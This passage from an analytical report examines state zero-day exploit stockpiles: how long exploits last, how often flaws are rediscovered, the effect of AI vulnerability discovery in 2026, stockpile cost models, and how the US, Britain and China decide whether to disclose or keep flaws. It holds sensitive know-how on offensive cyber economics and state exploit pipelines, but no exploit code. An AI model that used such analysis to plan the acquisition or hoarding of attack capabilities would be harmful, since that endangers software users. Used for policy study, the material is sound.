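| Others discussed it publicly, without a fix | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| The vendor removed it by rewriting the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret in a maintained product or disclosed by others. They could not average the lifetimes because 64 of the exploits were still secret, so they estimated the chance that an exploit would stay secret to each age. They estimated that a quarter are disclosed within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stay secret for more than 9.53 years.

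An average also requires a guess about how long the survivors will last. Ablon and Bogart assumed that an exploit faces the same risk of discovery at every age, which they estimated at 0.145 a year:

average life = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9 years

The margin of error for the average lifespan runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years. That estimate assumes a constant risk of disclosure, which fits the later years better than the first. Outsiders disclosed 26 of the 127 flaws in the first year, or about 21 percent, and then about 10 percent of the remainder in each of the next five years. The flaws disclosed early may have been easier to find, in which case an exploit that has survived a year is less likely to be disclosed than a new one. But the numbers are small, and Ablon and Bogart thought the risk was roughly constant.

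*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found no feature of an exploit that reliably predicted a long life. Exploits that work over a network lasted 5.1 years on average, and those that need existing access to the machine lasted 7.6, but the margins of error overlap. Five of the exploits in the study were for the software that runs virtual computers, which an attacker might have to break out of to reach model weights. Outsiders had disclosed the flaw behind only one of the five.

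### Why the same study gives 13.5 percent and 5.7 percent

A constant risk of 0.145 a year means that a state would lose this share of its exploits annually:

1 − e^(−0.145) ≈ 13.5 percent

Yet the study's most quoted finding is that others discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. The difference comes mainly from the denominator. For the lower figure, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that reviews its stock once a year and throws out the dead exploits. They divided the number that had died each year by the whole stock, then took the median of the yearly results, 5.76 percent.

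The whole stock came from a wider set of 192 exploits, many of which had little chance of being counted as found by others. In a typical year, about 12 percent of the stock was for abandoned products, 16 percent was for code that the vendor had rewritten, and 17 percent had an uncertain status. Only about 48 percent consisted of secret flaws in maintained products. Dividing the deaths by that group plus the deaths themselves gives a much higher rate:

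5.76 / (47.7 + 5.76) ≈ 10.8 percent

This is rough, because it combines medians that Ablon and Bogart calculated separately. Two other things probably explain the rest of the gap. The yearly results varied a good deal, and a median gives little weight to unusually bad years. BUSBY also withheld 20 to 30 of its recent exploits because of current operations, so the data for later years include few new exploits, which die fastest.

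The length of the review period matters just as much. The median loss was 0.87 percent with a review every 90 days and 40 percent over all 14 years, so a claim that rediscovery is rare or common means little without a time period. For a state that owns working exploits against current products, 13.5 percent a year is a better guide than 5.7 percent.

Even 13.5 percent may be too low, because the 127 exploits exclude those that stopped working when the vendor rewrote its code. Several developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose most of their exploits this way, but in BUSBY's records outsiders found 75 of its flaws and rewriting removed 21, though the 24 uncertain cases could narrow the difference. Counting the 21 as losses would cut the average life to about 6 years and raise the yearly loss to about 15 percent, if they had been observed for as long on average as the other exploits. The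 exploits would still work on customers who hadn't installed the rewritten version.

Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders seem to have lasted less time than its others. It bought nine, and the seven that others later exposed had lasted 1.4 years on average. The remaining exploits that were exposed, which are the fair comparison, lasted about 2.3 years according to the yearly table in Ablon and Bogart's study. With only seven cases, the difference could easily be chance, but Ablon and Bogart suggest that it may be a reason to build exploits in-house.

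Buyers may not mind if an exploit is short-lived. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, and that the team preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

### How often others find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of secret flaws that someone else finds in a given time. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, thought RAND's rate looked far too low, but it based this mainly on a general impression among people who collect vulnerability data. It also objected, fairly, that outsiders could not check RAND's closed data set.

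In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected serious flaws from the bug reports of four software products and counted those that at least two independent parties had reported. Other researchers could check most of these records.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
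| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. The original estimate was 15 to 20 percent within a year, as reported in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier attributed the error to trusting the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. An interim table in Herr, Ablon and colleagues' slides for the Black Hat security conference gave 10.1 percent for the four products together.

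In the July version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the NSA kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this within weeks, calling it at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the US agencies knows which flaws they keep.

The corrected 12.7 percent is close to the 13.5 percent implied by RAND's data, but the two rates cover very different lengths of time. People stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, so Herr and colleagues could usually observe each one for only weeks or months. Within a month of the first report, someone else had reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws and 13.9 percent of the Android flaws. The risk of outsiders finding one of BUSBY's flaws averaged about 1.2 percent a month, so public bug hunters duplicated each other's work roughly six to twelve times as often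 over the same length of time.

This is probably because the samples contain different kinds of flaws. The Harvard data includes only flaws that somebody found and chose to report, which favours those that are easier to find. Many bug hunters run similar automated tools on the same popular products, whereas private teams often search by hand for flaws that the tools miss. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, are consistent with this. Its researchers duplicated 16.9 percent of the most serious flaws, but 28.1 and 25.8 percent of those in the next two grades of severity.

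The Harvard figures also miss some duplicates. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. Still, a state's best exploits presumably resemble BUSBY's more than a typical bug report. A state that relied on flaws an automated tool could find would lose them faster.

The Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked NSA hacking tools, gave outsiders a glimpse of a real state's stock of exploits. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of the five serious flaws in that leak. Five flaws are far too few to show how often this happens, and nobody outside the NSA knows how long it had held them.

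### The zero-days that attackers got caught using

Google's threat intelligence team counts zero-days when somebody detects an attack that uses them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) includes only flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public.

| Zero-days detected in use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Linked to Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
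| Linked to criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |

In 2025, for the first time, Google linked more zero-days to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Among states, China's groups used the most. Google linked five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. Just over half of the zero-days linked to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products, which fits the lower prices brokers offered for edge-device flaws.

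An exploit enters the count only after someone detects the attack and discloses the flaw, so the count can't show how many zero-days states hold or use. All 90 flaws from 2025 now have fixes. If investigators catch half of what attackers use, the true figure for 2025 is 180, and if they catch a tenth, it is 900. The best-hidden exploits are the most likely to be missing. Charrier and colleagues say their 14 edge-device cases probably understate the problem, because most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders. They also think browser zero-days fell to under 10 percent of the total partly because browsers have improved and partly because attackers now hide better.

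Better detection can also raise the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. Investigators recovered more complete exploit chains from phones in 2025 than before, and a chain of three flaws adds three to the total.

How long an exploit stays usable probably depends heavily on how the attacker uses it. In 2025 criminals used a zero-day in Oracle's business software against many companies, starting by 9 August and perhaps on 10 July. Oracle released a fix weeks later. By contrast, none of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use had made one of their exploits unusable. This is weak evidence, because sellers seldom learn what their customers do, but a state that uses an exploit on a few chosen targets gives defenders fewer chances to notice it.

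States can also steal information that could help them replace the exploits they lose. Google described a Chinese campaign in 2025 that took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code, which could help the attackers find new flaws in those companies' products.

### What AI did to discovery and patching in 2026

AI tools can shorten an exploit's life by helping defenders find the same flaw, but they can also help attackers find a replacement. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that new entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to have been exploited rose only 10 percent, to 495.

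VulnCheck identified 1,061 catalogued flaws found with AI assistance. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all new flaws. This figure doesn't show whether AI is destroying secret exploits, because it doesn't indicate whether attackers already had exploits for any of the 14 before the AI tools found them.

The best-known effort is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning that attackers could use AI to find flaws and hijack systems. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Claude models. By VulnCheck's count, only 126 had led to published catalogue entries, and attackers had exploited one. Anthropic's public ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, and more than 150 findings were past the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy.

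These numbers suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than confirming, fixing and publishing them. They don't show how many flaws vendors have fixed, since a vendor can repair its software without creating a catalogue entry. A secret exploit keeps working until the vendor fixes the flaw and the target installs the update, so the new findings would shorten exploit lifetimes only as vendors worked through the backlog.

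VulnCheck concluded that people had overhyped AI's effect relative to the evidence so far. The company sells information about which flaws attackers actually exploit, so it benefits if people believe that those few flaws matter more than the many new ones. Its data end in June, and its count of AI discoveries includes only those publicly credited to AI, so it would miss an intelligence agency using AI to find flaws.

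VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Defenders therefore have less time to install updates, but the figure covers only flaws that are already public, so it doesn't show how long a secret flaw stays secret.

Exploits also remain useful after the flaws they target become public. In 148 of the 495 cases, the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the flaw was published. A company that updates its systems promptly would be safe from most of those attacks, so an attacker would need a zero-day.

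Nobody appears to have published data since RAND's that track secret exploits over their whole lifetimes, so there is no measured evidence that lifetimes have shortened, though they may well have. If AI tools examine code as closely as the best human researchers, they should find more of the deeply buried flaws that used to go unnoticed for years, and the difference between BUSBY's flaws and ordinary bug reports would shrink. If the yearly loss rose from 13.5 to 50 percent, the average life would fall to about 17 months. For that to happen, outsiders would have to find a state's flaws nearly five times as fast as they found BUSBY's.

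### What it costs to keep a stockpile

The yearly cost of keeping a stockpile at the same size is the number of exploits times the share lost in a year times the cost of a replacement. The table uses a hypothetical state that wants 20 working exploit chains and pays $2 million for each new one.

| Share lost each year | Average life | Chains to replace | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 6.9 years | 2.7 | $5.4 million |
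| 25% | 3.5 years | 5 | $10 million |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 10 | $20 million |

Even the highest figure is only about 3 percent of the $652 million budgeted in 2013 for GENIE, the NSA's break-in programme. The state would also have to pay to adapt its surviving exploits to new software versions, and it might never use some of them. One development group told Ablon and Bogart that half of its exploits went unused.

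A chain is more fragile than a single exploit, because it stops working when a vendor fixes any one of its flaws. With three flaws that each carry a 13.5 percent risk, the chance of losing the chain in a year is

1 − 0.865³ ≈ 35 percent

If the state had to replace the whole chain each time one link broke, the yearly cost for 20 chains would be about $14 million. But it can often replace just the broken link. If each link costs a third as much as a chain, the yearly cost falls back to $5.4 million, though the chain is useless until the new link is ready. Building that link usually takes weeks if the state already knows of another suitable flaw. BUSBY finished 71 percent of its exploits within a month of finding the flaw, although one took 955 days.

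AI could also make replacements cheaper. If the yearly loss rose to 50 percent but the cost of a new chain fell from $2 million to $540,000, the state would still spend $5.4 million a year. The supply of skilled researchers may limit the state more than money does. Ablon and Bogart collected estimates in 2017 that put the number of top-level vulnerability researchers between 300 and 3,000. A state that had to replace ten chains a year instead of three would need more of their time unless AI did much of the work.

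Shorter lives would cause more trouble for a long operation against one target. Suppose an operation will need a particular kind of exploit two years from now, and the state has three suitable ones. If 13.5 percent of exploits are lost each year, the chance that at least one of the three still works is about 98 percent. If 50 percent are lost each year, the chance is 58 percent, and the state would need 14 exploits to bring it back to 98 percent. These figures assume that exploits fail independently, which is optimistic, since researchers who hear of one flaw tend to search the same code for others.

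Fourteen exploits at $2 million each would cost $28 million. That is nearly three times the budget ceiling for an operation at OC4, RAND's second-highest attacker grade, but less than 3 percent of the ceiling at OC5. The full cost would count toward one operation only if the exploits were useless against other targets.

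## How do governments decide which vulnerabilities to keep secret?

A government that keeps a vulnerability for its own hackers also leaves its own citizens and companies exposed to it, including its AI developers. The United States handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies review newly found flaws and decide whether to tell the vendor. ("Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests.)

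The process dates from 2010, but the government kept it secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process as evidence that the government favoured disclosure. But Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the agencies had mostly ignored the process. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told her that only the NSA reviewed its flaws between 2010 and 2013, and did so internally.

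The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described it as a response to calls for openness, which had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak. The charter still appears to be in force.

### From discovery to decision

Under the 2017 charter, an agency must submit a flaw if the government learned of it after February 2010 and neither the vendor nor the public knows about it. The agency describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to agree with the recommendation or object.

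If an agency objects, it has seven business days to look for a compromise with the agency that submitted the flaw. Unresolved cases go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Its members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

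Most of the ten voting agencies do little or no hacking, so the intelligence agencies don't obviously control the vote. But the NSA probably finds many of the flaws, and its experts know best how valuable each one is. An agency with no hackers would struggle to challenge a claim that a flaw is irreplaceable.

The charter lists four groups of considerations, without weights or a formula:

| Interest | Examples of what the board considers |
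|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, whether users would install a fix |
| Intelligence, police and military use | How valuable the flaw is against important targets, whether other methods would work, whether disclosure would reveal sources |
| Commerce | How companies would react if they learned that the government had known |
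| Foreign relations | How other countries would react |

The board should favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Short of full disclosure, it can tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or inform allies in secret. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it must review the decision every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it. According to Zetter, the board must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

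Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even vendors struggle to judge these risks. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or banking machines. If she is right, the board is often guessing when it answers the first question in the table.

### Flaws that skip the review

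Agencies don't have to submit every flaw for review. The 2017 charter makes exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations, and leaves the details to a classified annex. The 2010 version was more explicit, exempting flaws that an agency had bought under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government had shared under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair, and the members learn how many each agency has.

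Zetter points out that a seller would need a non-disclosure agreement to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several buyers may already hold, which are probably among the riskiest to keep secret. Peter Williams's sales showed the risk, since the Russian broker that bought the stolen tools from him passed them on to others.

An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning what it is. In 2016 the FBI bought a method for unlocking an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. It declined to submit the method for review, saying it had not bought the technical details.

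### The only published count

The only public figures come from ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the US government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in an earlier year. ODNI could not report how many of the disclosed flaws vendors had fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

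The law requires an unclassified appendix for every year since 2018, but apparently only the one for 2023 has become public. Senator Ron Wyden, a critic of government secrecy, published it in early 2025. The classified version also gives Congress the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they excluded. Wyden's office told Zetter that even this is not enough for oversight, because the public can't see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

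ODNI did not say why the board released the ten flaws it reconsidered. If the board did so because it had caught foreign hackers using them, they would be rare evidence of how often states hold the same flaws. They would be much weaker evidence if the board released them because the NSA no longer needed them.

### How large is the stockpile?

The government has not published how many flaws it keeps, though officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through review.

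In 2016 Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, used official statements and leaked material to estimate that the United States held dozens of zero-days and added fewer than ten a year. The two figures are consistent, since a state that added five to nine zero-days a year would eventually hold about 35 to 62 if each lasted 6.9 years, the average in the RAND study of exploit lifetimes.

Budgets could allow for many more vulnerabilities. The $25.1 million the NSA set aside for buying vulnerabilities in 2013 would pay for roughly 260 to 560 at the $45,000 to $95,000 Hacking Team paid for some of its exploits, but only 12 at $2 million each. The estimate depends heavily on price, and it leaves out the flaws the agency found itself.

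In 2013, Stefan Frei of the security firm NSS Labs analysed ten years of records from two programmes that bought flaws and reported them to vendors. He found that outsiders privately knew of at least 58 flaws in Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and Adobe products on any given day. This figure covers only one small part of the market, so it doesn't show what any government held.

The 2023 count allows a further check. Suppose the stockpile S stays the same size from year to year. It loses the 10 flaws that the board releases on reconsideration, plus those that outsiders find, which RAND's data put at 0.145 of the stock per year. The board must therefore add the same number:

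flaws newly kept each year = 10 + 0.145 × S

Adding the 29 flaws the board disclosed on first review gives the total number of new submissions. The table shows what different stockpiles would imply.

| Stockpile | Newly kept each year | Disclosed on first review | Disclosed sooner or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 25 | 54% | 73% |
| 300 | 54 | 35% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 155 | 16% | 21% |

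The same 39 disclosures are consistent with a stockpile of 30 or 1,000, so the stockpile's size can't be inferred from the count alone. In a stable stockpile, however, the share disclosed on first review could not exceed 29 out of 39, or 74 percent, which is below the official 90 percent. Either the official figure includes flaws disclosed after a delay, or 2023 was an unusual year, perhaps because the board was clearing out old flaws. If the 90 percent claim refers to eventual disclosure and still holds, the stockpile is about 30, which is close to Healey's estimate.

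That figure would cover only the flaws that went through review. Exempt flaws would add to it, and nobody outside the government has a good basis for estimating how many there are. A total in the dozens or low hundreds seems more likely than one in the thousands, but the evidence is weak.

### The case for keeping flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, defended keeping some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). An intelligence service that disclosed every flaw it found would have to rely more on agents, allies and stolen passwords.

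The evidence on lifetimes supports him to some extent. If outsiders find only about 13.5 percent of a state's flaws in a year, disclosing one usually takes nothing away from an enemy that year. But RAND counted a flaw as found only when somebody made it public. A foreign spy agency that finds the same flaw will keep it secret, so the true overlap between states could be higher, and that overlap matters most to defenders.

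Disclosure also protects only those who install the fix, and attackers can study a fix to learn how the flaw works. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A week later, according to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, the United States had patched just over a quarter of its exposed services and China about 4 percent. Disclosure therefore left millions of American systems open for a time. But American spies would also have kept most of their access in China for at least that week, which weakens the case for secrecy.

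### The case for disclosing them

A stockpile can leak all at once. The best-known case is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017 and other hackers then used in attacks around the world. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about the hoarding of exploits. Supporters of secrecy reply that agencies should guard their tools better, and that Microsoft had released a fix before the leak. This is only partly convincing, because many victims had not installed the fix and an agency can't count on learning of a theft in time to warn the vendor.

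A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a flaw gives a government intelligence worth $20 million a year, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that hostile hackers will find or steal it. Keeping it makes sense only if the harm they could do, beyond what they would do after a disclosure, is below

$20 million / 0.05 = $400 million

The harm would be far lower for a flaw in equipment that few people outside a foreign army use, and could easily be higher for one in Windows. People who accept the same 5 percent figure can still disagree about the harm, which Moussouris thinks nobody can estimate well.

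The case for disclosing a flaw also depends on how many others the product has. Each disclosure makes a product noticeably safer if it has only a few flaws, but if it has hundreds, an attacker who loses one will find another, so the government gives up a tool for little gain in security.

### What AI changes

AI tools have made this last argument more pressing. By May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). That is over 250 times the number that the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023, though a spy agency would have little use for most of the 10,000. Che calls this a shift from scarcity to "zero-day abundance", in which flaws that governments used to hoard become available to any educated user of AI.

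If abundance makes flaws shorter-lived and easier to replace, governments have less reason to keep them secret. But each extra disclosure helps less when vendors can't keep up with the reports they already have. On balance, this probably favours disclosing flaws in widely used products, whose vendors are likely to fix serious flaws quickly, and makes less difference for obscure products.

Daniel argues in *After the Flood* (2026), written with Healey, that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the US process, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. No revised charter appears to have followed, but on 14 July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle alongside the existing process. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse in which government and industry use AI to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes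 Flight* (2026), participation is voluntary, and the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run the clearinghouse.

The executive order behind Gold Eagle gave the NSA's director a part in setting it up, so companies might reasonably worry that flaws they report for repair will reach the government's hackers first. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the launch announcement left open how long findings would stay among the participants. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the pool of reported flaws will become a high-value target, since a thief who got in would find many unfixed flaws in one place.

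Private companies now make similar decisions. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector equities process, because the company chose which firms could use its model to find and fix flaws before others had such tools. An AI developer in that position has knowledge that a foreign state would want, as well as its model weights.

Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law, so an administration can change the rest of the US process if it notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the government coming to keep flaws secret by default, unless there was a reason to disclose them.

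### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also starts from a presumption of disclosure, according to the account of its process it published in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive oversees the system and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and then the foreign secretary.

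The British process is more concentrated than the American one. GCHQ runs it and other departments join when needed, whereas the Treasury and the Commerce Department have permanent seats on the American board. Britain has stronger outside supervision, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent senior judge, reviews how GCHQ applies the process. Britain does not appear to publish a yearly count.

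Britain's GCHQ need not review a flaw that an ally has already put through a similar process, and American agencies can skip the review for a flaw they received under a foreign agreement. A flaw that one country passes to the other may therefore be reviewed only once, by officials mainly concerned with their own country's networks.

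## How does China direct vulnerability research to the state?

The Chinese government collects software flaws that private companies find, as well as those its own agencies obtain. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. American and British officials, by contrast, decide what to do with flaws that their own agencies have found, bought or received from allies. China doesn't have to buy the reported flaws from brokers, but how much it saves depends on how many of the reports reach its hackers and how long the flaws stay usable after that.

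### What the rules require

Three agencies issued the rules: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) gives the date of issue as 12 July 2021. According to the law firm Garrigues, a supplier that finds a flaw must verify it, notify the upstream supplier at once if the flaw is in that supplier's component, and report it to an MIIT website within two days. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the two-day duty, for network operators as well as suppliers.

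Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery therefore has to go to the company, which must then tell the ministry. The rules ban disclosure to foreign entities other than the product's maker, though Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the ban without that exception. A Chinese researcher can report an iPhone flaw to Apple, but can't legally sell it to a broker abroad.

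The best-known enforcement case came within months. An engineer at Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great deal of software uses, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The rules required that report, but they also required Alibaba to tell the ministry, which it had not done. Regulators suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The case shows that regulators enforce the duty, but also that one of China's largest technology firms had failed to comply with it and that the penalty was mild.

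### From the industry ministry to the hackers

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an earlier Atlantic Council report, gives the most detailed account of what happens next. Its evidence comes from the rules, membership lists and archived Chinese web pages, and is stronger for the early steps than for the last one.

| Step | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies to MIIT | The rules; lists of 103 firms that take part in MIIT's databases | Outsiders can't see which flaws firms leave out |
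| MIIT to the police and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents | The rules require it | A legal duty doesn't show that the sharing happens |
| CNCERT/CC to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service | The ministry's Beijing technical office is on the list of partners that receive CNCERT/CC's data | Access doesn't prove use |
| Ministry of State Security to hackers | A 2017 statistical study of the ministry's own database | It predates the rules and concerns flaws that arrived by another route |

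CNCERT/CC's listed partners also include Topsec, an army contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack techniques. Hackers could therefore get the reports without the intelligence service passing them on. But Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any individual flaw from a company's report to an attack.

The 2017 Recorded Future study examined a public database that the Ministry of State Security runs. It concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's monthly reports stop in November 2017, when the study came out, and the ministry later removed the historical data. This is good evidence that the ministry has used reported flaws before, so it would likely use the new ones too.

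Other sources are more definite but add little evidence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Temple-Raston (2024) reported that the law had "short-circuited" the costly search for flaws, but relied on the Atlantic Council for the link to state hackers. In 2022 Microsoft called the rules a "likely" cause of increased zero-day use by Chinese groups, based on less than a year of data. Google's counts of detected zero-days linked to Chinese espionage show no clear rise between 2023 and 2025.

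Some evidence suggests that the system works badly. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but published only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT is not telling manufacturers about flaws that others report, since CNCERT/CC would otherwise have published them once fixes came out. One foreign firm told them that it submitted its own flaws to MIIT, got no reports about its products in return, and heard much less from Chinese researchers than before. But the number of published flaws would also fall if MIIT were slow to share reports with CNCERT/CC, or if researchers had stopped reporting. In either case, fewer flaws would reach the intelligence service by this route.

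### The intelligence service's own suppliers

The Ministry of State Security gets flaws more directly from private companies that agree to supply its database. The number of these "technical support units" grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, including five critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all three tiers and calculated that the 151 firms employ at least 1,190 researchers and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones.

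These figures are what the membership rules require. Nobody outside the ministry has counted what the firms deliver, and some may fall short while others send far more. A firm that needs 35 flaws can also meet most of its target with minor ones and keep its best work for a paying customer. Even a "critical" rating measures how much damage a flaw could do, not whether an attacker could exploit it reliably without the victim noticing.

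Few of the 1,190 researchers are likely to be among the world's best. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees put the number of people worldwide who consistently produce zero-day exploits in the low hundreds. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies argued in War on the Rocks that China relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find important flaws. He also found that a company's reports to foreign reward programmes tend to drop when one or two of its people change jobs. If elite researchers are this scarce, a quota spread over 151 firms will mostly collect the work of average researchers.

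### The hacking contests

China began keeping its best researchers out of foreign contests before it wrote the rules on reporting flaws. Chinese teams had excelled at Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers break into popular products for cash and the organisers pass the flaws to the vendors. Vumetric's *So nice of China to put all of its network zero-day vulns* (2021) quotes Brian Gorenc, then the contest's head, as saying that they stopped taking part after 2017 because of regulatory changes. Accounts differ on whether the ban dates from 2017 or 2018, but the March 2018 contest was the first without Chinese teams. The chief executive of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, had called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would submit flaws to the intelligence service's database instead of competing abroad.

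The Tianfu Cup, first held in Chengdu in November 2018, replaced the foreign contests. At that first event, Qihoo 360 researcher Qixun Zhao won $200,000 for an exploit chain that took over an iPhone remotely. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that China had used the exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before the fix, and that American officials had detected this and told Apple.

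DeSombre Bernsen explains that a contest entry could reach the state so quickly because a 2018 regulation required organisers to report flaws found in domestic contests to the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gave entries that weren't yet complete exploit chains to private firms to finish. The iPhone case is stronger evidence than the database records because it links an exploit with a known author and date to particular victims. It's only one case, however, and the public account of how the exploit reached the hackers depends heavily on American officials.

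Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for that kind of exploit that year, so the state may have got a working iPhone exploit chain for a $200,000 prize, about 7 percent of the highest advertised price. But the state got only about two months of use from it, and a buyer who kept the flaw secret might have had years.

The contest has since become smaller and more secretive. It paid out $1.9 million in 2021, focused on Chinese products in 2023, and did not run in 2024 or 2025. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security, with a prize pool of 1 million yuan (about $140,000), according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. The targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and VMware's software for running virtual computers, and the organisers published no results. VPNCentral is a minor site, but ThreatCluster's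 *China's Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Returns with Reduced Rewards* (2026), a digest of other coverage, also describes much lower prizes and dates a Bloomberg report on the revival to 11 February.

If the figure is right, the whole prize pool was less than the average of $162,500 that Peter Williams received for each component he sold to a Russian broker. A researcher with a new iPhone chain would have little financial reason to enter. The ministry may reward winners in other ways, such as with jobs and contracts, or it may use the contest to find promising people and get its best exploits elsewhere.

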